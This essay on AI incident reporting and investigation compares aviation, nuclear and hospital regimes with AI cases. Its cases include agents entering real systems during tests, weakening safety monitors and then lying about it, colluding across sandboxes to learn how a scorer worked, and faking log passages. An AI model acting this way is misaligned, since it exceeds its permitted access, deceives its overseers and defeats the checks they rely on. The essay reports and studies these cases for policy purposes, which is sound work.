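Gemini was supposed to retrieve information from a fictional company's software in a closed environment. But the environment had an unintended internet connection, and the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one protected system. In the other two cases, it used credentials it found in a public repository. Google says the model stopped each time it realised the target was real.

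The companies needed to hear about this even though Google says the model did no damage, because any criminal who looked could also have found the credentials that Gemini could find in public. Google says it contacted the companies but has not said when.

Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July, about two months after the event. Most AI reporting rules place the duty on the developer, so a tester who is slow to notice an incident or pass on the news delays the start of the developer's deadline. A contract between them could fix this by requiring the tester to tell the developer within a day.

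The tester and the developer each know things that the other does not. The tester controls the environment and can see whether one fault has affected several clients' models. According to Irregular, the same security issues lay behind similar incidents with other developers' models. The developer knows how it trained the model and whether the model has behaved this way elsewhere. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations about how tests with internet access would run. If they had not agreed on who would control the internet connection, they may also not have decided who would report an escape through it.

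Whichever of them learns of a break-in first should tell the affected company directly, without waiting to agree on whose fault it was. They can then send the government a joint report that describes the shared fault once and lists every developer whose models it affected. The company may get two calls, but that is better than getting none because each assumed the other had called. Australia's aviation rules divide the duty to report in a similar way.

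### Governments at home and abroad

A government needs to know whether an event is still going on, who else it may reach and which department can act. It needs to be told soon after the affected party, or at the same time if the danger is spreading. It also needs someone ready to receive the message. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond. OpenAI's email, for example, took nine days to move through the Australian government.

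The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 divide reporting into three steps: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly. The order is sensible because the people who can stop the harm are told first and those who could exploit an early announcement are told last. But the agencies list reporting as the last of five stages, after recovery, and an organisation that followed the stages in order would repeat OpenAI's mistake. The agencies advise organisations to consult the practices throughout an incident, which suggests that they did not intend the stages to be followed that way.

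They also recommend that an organisation rehearse its reporting along with its technical response, and that it open a channel for reports from people its agents may have affected, who may notice the problem first, as Hugging Face did. Both steps would have helped in 2026. In a press release, NSA (2026) and its partners "strongly encourage" every organisation that uses such systems to adopt the practices, though there is no penalty for not doing so.

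Neither the practices nor the new American laws settle who should tell a foreign government about a failure. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers this for nuclear power. Governments adopted it five months after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after radiation alarms had gone off at a nuclear plant in Sweden.

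The convention applies if an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The country where the accident happened must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then promptly supply any other information it has that could help limit the consequences, such as the assumed cause, the weather and monitoring results. It only has to report what it knows at the time, but must add to this at suitable intervals. Each country must also name a contact point that is available at all times.

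An AI version could copy most of this. The treaty's duty to send what one has and add to it later is a form of staged reporting. The contact point would have prevented the most avoidable failure in the Medicare case, in which OpenAI used a public address and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear for days. At least one developer has prepared for such reporting. The Chinese company Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had a 24-hour communication protocol and named contacts at government agencies.

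The convention's weaknesses would carry over too. It has no penalties, the country where the accident happens judges whether the release could matter to its neighbours, and reports of accidents with nuclear weapons are voluntary. A government might likewise claim that it need not tell its neighbours about a military AI agent. The nuclear convention can still work when some accidents go unreported because other countries can measure radiation themselves, as Sweden did. A country may mistake an intrusion by an escaped agent for ordinary hacking, and without a notice its officials may never learn that the agent came from an AI company.

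A government can also pass on only what it knows. The US government could not have warned the Australian government about the Medicare breach unless OpenAI had told it first. A treaty on AI incidents would therefore need domestic rules that require companies to report incidents to their own government. Companies should still warn foreign victims directly, so that the warning doesn't have to go through two governments before it reaches the people who can fix the vulnerability.

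### Other developers and laboratories

Peers need the lesson from an event more than its details. If a safety cabinet's seal fails, other laboratories need to know the model of cabinet and how to test the seal, but not which laboratory it happened in. Developers that use the same testing firm need to know that the firm's closed environment may not be closed, and within days if their own tests are running in it.

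The main arrangement for sharing among AI developers is an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's member companies signed in March 2025. The Forum has tried it out among six of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models that people could exploit, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards;
- threats to the models, such as a group that is trying to steal one;
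- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biology, hacking or acting autonomously.

Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, for instance to improve safeguards or plan their response to an incident. Lawyers also had to design the exchange to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may tell each other. These limits make it easier for companies to speak openly to their rivals.

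They also leave gaps. A mistake in a tester's network settings is not a flaw in a model, a threat to a model or a dangerous capability, although what the model did with the open connection might count as a dangerous capability. Four members of the Forum have had models reach real systems in tests where Irregular was the evaluator, and Irregular says it warned the developers. Irregular is not among the six companies, and neither are Hugging Face, xAI or any Chinese developer. The Forum wants to bring in other developers of advanced models and to explore sharing with governments.

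Outsiders have little evidence about how well the arrangement works. The Forum writes that its first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but gives no examples or counts. Some exchanges may have to stay confidential, since a company would stop describing its weaknesses if the Forum published them. The Forum could still publish the number of warnings, how long each took to reach members, and how many led a member to change something.

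The Forum also argues that sharing information should not trigger a duty to report it, because companies would then share less. It is right that a company should not face extra obligations just because it spoke to its peers, but the company should still have to report any event it would have had to report if it had told no one.

### The public, and the cases a company chooses to tell

People need to know whether an event affected them, whether they should do anything, and whether those in charge are dealing with it. In the Medicare case, the most useful fact for most Australians was that OpenAI had found no sign of access to medical records. The timing also needs care. The released messages show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, and announcing it before the flaw was fixed could have attracted other intruders.

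Once the repair is complete, that reason for silence no longer applies. Google said nothing publicly about the Gemini cases until the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them, nearly two months after Irregular's notice. Irregular said it had fixed all known problems on its side weeks before then. Google has still not named the companies or the version of Gemini, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026). The companies may well prefer to stay anonymous, but disclosing the version would help other Gemini users and reveal almost nothing to an attacker.

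OpenAI has gone further and published a series of cases. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) puts the total at 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June. On 20 October, ABC News reported two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

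Such cases are good evidence that a kind of failure can happen. An engineer at another company who reads about an agent that weakened its monitor can check whether their own agents can do the same. But the series cannot show how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI chose the cases. Readers would see the same 19 cases whether OpenAI had found only those or had found 300 and published the ones that were easiest to explain. The cluster in May and June may mean that OpenAI's agents behaved worst then, or that its reviewers examined those months most closely.

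OpenAI could make the series much more informative without revealing anything sensitive. It could state its standard for publishing a case, how many runs it searched, how many cases met the standard and how many it left out. The search that found the Medicare breach covered billions of runs, so even a rough count would give readers a rate to compare with later ones. An outside evaluator could then draw a random sample of the unpublished cases and say whether they were less serious.

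### Details that could help someone cause harm

Some accurate reports are dangerous to publish. Anyone could have repeated the attack on the Medicare server if OpenAI had published the commands before Services Australia repaired the server. The mousepox paper raised a similar problem in biology.

A software flaw becomes harmless once everyone using the software has fixed it, so the finder can agree on a date for publishing the details. But knowledge of how to make a virus resistant to a vaccine stays dangerous until there is a better vaccine, which may take decades or never arrive. A fixed delay is therefore not enough for the virus, and someone has to decide who may see the method at all.

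One solution is to release different parts of a report to different readers. Computer security teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol to label their messages by who may see them. Red messages are for named recipients only, amber for those who need them in the recipient's organisation and among its clients, green for the wider professional community, and clear for everyone. The American agencies' practices are labelled clear. A report on a dangerous event could have three layers.

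| Layer | Readers | An agent that breaks into a portal | A virus that unexpectedly defeats a vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted facts | The affected party and the specialists who must act | The commands that opened the server | The exact genetic change and how to make it |
| Shared lessons | Other developers or laboratories | What the agent did when its task stalled, and which controls failed to stop it | The kind of experiment to review first, and the early signs of danger |
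| Public summary | Everyone | The dates, the developer, what the agent reached and who learned of it when | The date, the institution, whether the virus exposed anyone and what officials decided |

In a tiered release, the hardest tier to run is the restricted one, where only approved people see the details. In December 2011, a US advisory board recommended that two research groups publish their general findings on bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, but leave out the methods. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the methods would get them privately. Nobody had a working system for deciding who qualified or for sending them the details across borders. In March 2012, after the researchers had revised their papers, the board changed its advice, and the journals published both in full within months. Tiered release needs someone to approve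 access and a way to send the details, both in place before a dangerous result appears.

Critics object that secrecy lets organisations hide their own faults, since the one that decides what is too dangerous to publish often has the most to hide. The Medicare documents support this objection. They show that OpenAI took 29 days to send an email, that the agency checked its inbox once a day, and that the prime minister's office heard nine days later. Publishing these details would not help a hacker, but people in Australia learned much of this only because a senator asked.

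Reports can usually separate methods from conduct. Methods may need protection because readers could use them to repeat the harm. Facts about conduct, such as when managers learned of a problem and whom they told, almost never need protection, so they belong in the public summary even if they embarrass the organisation. The names of people who reported the problem are an exception and should stay confidential.

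Some facts will fall into both categories. If a laboratory skipped a step when killing a virus, the public may want to know about the fault, but the detail might also help someone who wants live virus. An outside reviewer who can read the whole report should decide such cases. If the reviewer withholds a fact, the public version should say so, and state what kind of fact it is and when the reviewer will reconsider it.

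## Investigating incidents and learning from them

An incident report usually describes what happened. It makes another accident less likely only if someone finds the cause and gets a product, procedure or flight route changed. Wei and Heim list other uses for reports, such as checking whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurers, and knowing the cause helps with these too.

### The aviation model

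In the United States, the NTSB investigates air accidents and the FAA regulates aviation. The board used to belong to the Department of Transportation, as the FAA still does. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, because investigators often have to ask whether the regulator made a mistake. In the crash near Dulles a few months earlier, for example, the FAA's own controllers had issued the confusing clearance.

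The board can compel witnesses and companies to give evidence. It cannot employ an expert on every aircraft, so it invites the airline, the manufacturer, the unions and the FAA to take part as "parties". They contribute engineers and pilots but may not send lawyers or insurers, and the board alone decides the probable cause. Giving organisations with a stake in the outcome early access to the evidence is a drawback, but an investigator who knew nothing about the aircraft would have to rely on the manufacturer anyway.

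Federal law bars the use of the board's final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Victims can still sue and use the facts that investigators collected. The board's conclusions therefore don't decide who pays, which gives witnesses less reason to shape their accounts around a future trial.

The National Transportation Safety Board usually ends an investigation with recommendations, which it cannot enforce. But the Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to each one addressed to it. The board then publicly grades the response and keeps the recommendation open until it accepts what the recipient has done or gives up. A refusal can be justified, because a regulator has to weigh costs that an investigator can ignore. Because the record is public, others can see who refused and judge the reasons.

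### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. The nearest thing so far is an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, which two staff members of the evaluator METR carried out with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, four weeks after agreeing terms with OpenAI.

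OpenAI chose the dates that the inquiry could cover, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

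OpenAI asked for the last question. It is a reasonable one, though it also directs attention to the test and away from the models.

The investigators were due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. For that visit and the next, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They had also spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

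The investigators did not learn until their third visit that a recurring word in the messages, which they had taken for a phase of a project, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. They also checked whether the larger collection was complete by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated from this that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. An investigator who sees only records that the company has picked cannot make such an estimate.

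The investigators could request data from OpenAI but could not search its systems. They also could not run the unreleased model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The data they did have included far more text than three people could read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using credits from OpenAI worth roughly $400,000. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR describes the analysis agents as often unreliable. The investigators checked samples by hand but found this difficult.

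Even so, the inquiry produced useful findings. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated were in contact with each other. Those that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, as early accounts had suggested. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Other developers can check their own tests for impossible tasks and unintended channels between agents.

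The agreed scope left out much of what an accident investigator would want to know:

- whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, and how it arose in training;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the intruders got;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

The inquiry's date range also excluded some events. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and later compromised parts of its infrastructure, after 13 July. TheZvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found the outside inquiry far more revealing than OpenAI's technical report, and complained that the company had reflected little on its decision-making and safety culture. METR's team could not examine those subjects because the inquiry's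 terms limited it to the agents' behaviour.

| | NTSB investigation | Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The board, under federal law | OpenAI, by invitation |
| Who sets the scope | The board | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed the questions |
| Time | Often a year or more | Six days on site |
| Access to evidence | The board can compel it | OpenAI decided what to supply |
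| Publication | The board decides | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
| Follow-up | The board tracks its recommendations | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI used its right to redact mainly to protect trade secrets. For example, it limited the public version to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100. METR's team wrote that, apart from what they noted in the text, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment. To their credit, they also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would not depend on companies' invitations.

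Arnold and Llerena, quoted in Common Dreams, argue that "no government agency has both the mandate and expertise" to examine the breach. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR.

The United States has tried a similar approach to computer attacks. In the spring of 2021 the Belfer Center at Harvard University held a workshop on investigating them as the NTSB investigates crashes, and in May President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board. In a 2024 report, the board sharply criticized Microsoft for security failures that had let Chinese hackers read officials' email. But the board could not compel anyone to provide evidence, some of its members worked for security companies, and it existed only by executive order. The Trump administration dismissed all its members in January 2025, while they were studying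 Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. A board investigating AI incidents would need a basis in statute and members whom an administration could not remove so easily.

### The records an AI investigation needs

Even with full legal powers, an investigator would fail if the developer had kept the wrong records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the possible causes of an incident to identify what evidence could test each one. It divides the causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a web page with hidden commands. These two kinds of factor lead to cognitive errors, which are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

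The false visa applications are an example of this. The explanations in the table are hypotheses, though Anthropic's account of "persistence" supports the training explanation.

| Kind of cause | Possible explanation | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | Training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks in spite of obstacles | System documentation: training data and methods, standing instructions |
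| Contextual factor | The practice form failed and the browser could reach the live site | Information about tools: error messages, permissions, allowed addresses |
| Cognitive error | The model treated the live site as another practice copy, or recognised it and went ahead | Activity logs: pages visited, commands, written reasoning |

The explanations can all be true at once, but they call for different fixes. Blocking the State Department's address would have prevented the filings without protecting any other website. Changing the training might protect every website, but it would take longer and could make the agent worse at its job. With only a log of the pages visited, Anthropic could have blocked the address but would have had little basis for changing the training.

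A model's written reasoning is valuable evidence, but it may not be a complete or honest account. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised a model for writing about cheating, and the model learned to hide its intentions. Agents may also tamper with the logs. METR's team found small faked passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of them obvious tests, and could not rule out subtler ones. A developer should therefore store the main log where the agent cannot access it.

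The framework covers managers in less detail. Ezell and colleagues modelled it on aviation's best-known scheme for classifying human error, which has separate levels for poor supervision and for the organisation's own practices. Their three groups include neither level, so an investigator might explain why an agent left its sandbox without asking who approved the sandbox or how much time they had to test it. Sidhu and colleagues fill this gap by asking developers to preserve organisational records too, including records of safeguards, design changes and how staff approved them.

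It is hard to decide how long to keep these records, because logs contain users' private conversations. Recent cases suggest that a month is too short. OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare breach 54 days after it happened, and Anthropic went back months to find its January incident. Developers could keep full logs of tests for years, since these contain little private data, and delete most customers' logs sooner unless someone reports a problem. Ezell and colleagues suggest including some information in the incident report and having developers and the businesses that use their agents keep the rest, which they would give to investigators on request.

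Organisations have to make these choices before anything goes wrong. One abstract for a May 2026 workshop, in a programme from NIST (2026), recommends arranging in advance to collect prompt logs and a baseline for detecting changes in a model's behaviour. The workshop report, announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists evidence collection as future work, along with deciding which duties belong to developers, to the businesses that deploy models and to users. The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October already include retaining evidence and verifying containment before restarting an agent.

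### Why rerunning an incident proves little

After many accidents, engineers can test the failed part again, but rerunning an AI model on the same task may produce different behaviour. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and one different choice early in a long task can change everything that follows. Microsoft warns incident responders that a prompt that produces a harmful answer today may produce a harmless one tomorrow. The websites an agent visited and the behaviour of any other agents it interacted with will also have changed.

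Suppose an agent submits a false form, and the developer repeats the task ten times without seeing it happen again. Even if the agent submitted false forms in 25% of runs, ten clean runs in a row would occur about one time in 18 (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 5.6%). If the rate were one in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Likewise, a developer who fixes a fault that appeared in 1% of runs needs about 300 clean runs before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

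The original log is better evidence of what happened than any rerun. Reruns, which require access to the model, are better for estimating how often a failure happens. OpenAI had good reason to lock away the model that attacked Hugging Face, but it could keep a sealed copy for approved investigators to run offline.

### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, drew on the breach in a brief of September 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

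1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of attributing actions to agents.
5. Specify which data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
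7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they make the changes, and ensure that the whole industry receives the lessons.

The recommendations on near misses, testing and safe harbours would bring AI practice closer to aviation's. The recommendation on independent investigations would fill a gap in Europe. OpenAI notified the authorities there about the breach, but GovAI points out that no rule requires an outside investigation. Independent investigations also depend on the recommendation about data, because an investigator cannot recover logs that a developer has deleted. Regulators would still need to define "sufficiently serious", and could start by including any event in which an agent enters a third party's computer systems without being instructed to.

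Attribution means identifying whose agent did something. Hugging Face announced the attack five days before OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own. An identifying signal in the agents' web traffic could have shortened that delay. However, a criminal running an open model would remove such a signal, and an agent trying to avoid detection might too.

The last recommendation may matter most. Hospitals and aviation both have long experience of collecting reports that nobody acted on.

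### Hospitals: 293 harms and five changes

Hospitals offer the best measurements of what reporting systems miss, because a reviewer can find harm in patients' records whether or not anyone reported it. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department published *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*. Doctors had reviewed the records of a sample of patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the American scheme for older and disabled people. They found 293 cases of harm. Hospital staff had reported 40 of them (14%), hospitals had investigated 28, and five had led to a change in policy or practice.

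Staff had often not thought of the harm as something to report, but under-reporting was only part of the problem. If staff had reported all 293 cases and hospitals had handled them as they did the 40 that were reported, about 37 changes would have followed. Making a change after each of the 40 existing reports would have produced 40. Neither figure is a realistic target, because not every harm calls for a new policy, but following up reports could have achieved about as much as collecting seven times as many.

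A 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, examined patients from October 2018. Hospitals had recorded about half of the harm but had investigated few of the events they recorded. The two reviews may have counted slightly differently, so the rise from 14% to a half is approximate. The share of harm recorded had apparently more than tripled, but the share of patients harmed had hardly changed, from 27% in October 2008 to 25% in October 2018, according to the inspector general's separate studies of those months.

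This is evidence against the idea that more reports alone will improve safety. It doesn't prove that reporting is useless, because the patients in 2018 may have been sicker, and harm might have risen without the reports.

In *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016), Carl Macrae, a safety researcher who had studied how airlines investigate incidents, argued that health care had copied aviation's forms and databases without the investigations behind them, and that it collects too many reports and does too little with them. Hospitals came to treat the number of reports as an achievement. In Macrae's account, airline investigators use reports to find new or poorly understood risks and then investigate them. A thousandth report of a patient falling out of bed adds almost nothing to what the hospital knows, but someone still has to process it.

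This criticism omits some uses of counting reports, such as detecting the same fault in many copies of an AI model. But a computer can do most of the counting, so investigators can spend their time on the reports that nobody can explain.

Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) reviewed the medical literature in *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* They found some evidence that reporting led hospitals to change their procedures, but little evidence that it improved patients' health or an organisation's culture.

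### The collision near Washington

Aviation has better investigators than most hospitals, but it can still fail to act. On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft.

The NTSB then examined existing flight data. Between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport handled 944,179 commercial flights. In 15,214 cases, or about 13 a day, an airliner and a helicopter were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In 85 cases, or about one every two weeks, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

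The larger number is weak evidence of danger, since aircraft near a busy airport often pass within a mile of each other safely. The 85 cases are much stronger evidence, as is the board's finding that at least once a month from 2011 to 2024, a helicopter came close enough to an airliner to trigger the airliner's alert to climb or descend. In more than half of those encounters the helicopter may have been above its permitted height, and two-thirds took place at night. The collision also happened at night, with the helicopter above its permitted height.

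In January 2026 the board placed most of the responsibility on the FAA. It found that the agency had put a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path, had not regularly reviewed the route or the data about it, and had not acted on earlier recommendations to reduce the danger. It also found that controllers had relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other.

Hindsight may make the warning look clearer than it was, because someone at the FAA would have had to pick out this route from nationwide data. But people who worked at the airport had already raised concerns about it, and the agency restricted helicopters there within days of the crash, so the remedy was known and quick to apply. The FAA had no one who was required to respond when the number of close encounters passed some limit. A rule could have required a named official to change the route, or explain in writing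 why not, after a certain number of the closest encounters in a year.

After the collision, the board graded the FAA's responses to its recommendations and published the grades. This lets anyone see where the two disagree, but the board cannot make the FAA comply. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the board rejected 11 of the FAA's 33 responses in September. One of these concerned ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast, which the FAA had not agreed to require. According to the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, it could have alerted the jet's pilot 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before.

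Congress can, but it had not done so by July, when the board was still urging it to reconcile rival House and Senate bills (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). In November the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned of continuing risks at the airport and called for stronger safety oversight and a full assessment of the airport's capacity (Ryan, 2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*).

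### What would prove that reporting works

Over the longer term, aviation's record looks like strong evidence for reporting. In *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?*, Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) calculated that the risk of death on commercial flights worldwide fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold improvement. Confidential reporting by pilots began in 1976 and grew greatly over the same period.

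Engines also became more reliable, simulators let crews practise emergencies, and new equipment warned pilots of mountains and other aircraft. The causes of the improvement are hard to separate. The Dulles crash, for example, led both to NASA's reporting system and to an FAA order that airliners carry an alarm for approaching terrain, and either could have prevented a similar crash. Safety also improved worldwide, starting before most countries had a system like NASA's.

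Individual cases offer better support. When NASA passed on reports of dangerously low clearances near Las Vegas, the FAA changed its procedures. The reports clearly led to the removal of a hazard, but nobody can know whether a plane would otherwise have crashed. Madsen and colleagues' study of airlines went further by comparing each airline with itself, but it measured learning from recorded near misses, not the effect of having a reporting system.

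Convincing proof would require comparing similar organisations that did and did not receive the lessons from reports, preferably chosen at random. It would also require a measure of harm that did not come from the reports. Otherwise a successful scheme could appear to cause accidents, because people would report more of them. The inspector general's reviews of patients' records are one such measure, and deaths in air crashes are another because nobody can overlook them.

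Serious accidents are usually too rare to show whether reporting prevents them. If an industry averages four a year and reporting prevents a quarter of them, the average falls to three. Without that improvement, the industry would still have three or fewer in about 43% of years by chance. Over ten years, it would expect 40 accidents but would still have about a 6% chance of 30 or fewer. Technology and traffic would also change enough in that time to obscure the effect of reporting.

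A faster test would count hazards. Suppose an investigation finds that a common setting leaves sandboxes connected to the internet. A regulator could choose 30 of 60 companies at random to receive the full findings, including the cause and a recommended repair, and send the other 30 the brief alert they get now. Both groups would be warned, because withholding the warning would be wrong. Three months later, inspectors who did not know which version each company had received would check all 60. If 12 companies in the first group and 21 in the second still had the open connection, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference, and the regulator would have good evidence that investigating and explaining an incident removes more hazards than only announcing it.

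That result would still not show that there were fewer disasters. Someone would also have to show that open connections lead to harm, which the Hugging Face breach has made easier to argue, and that companies that closed them did not simply move the risk elsewhere. If the two groups did not differ, the regulator would have reason to spend less on writing up findings and more on inspections.
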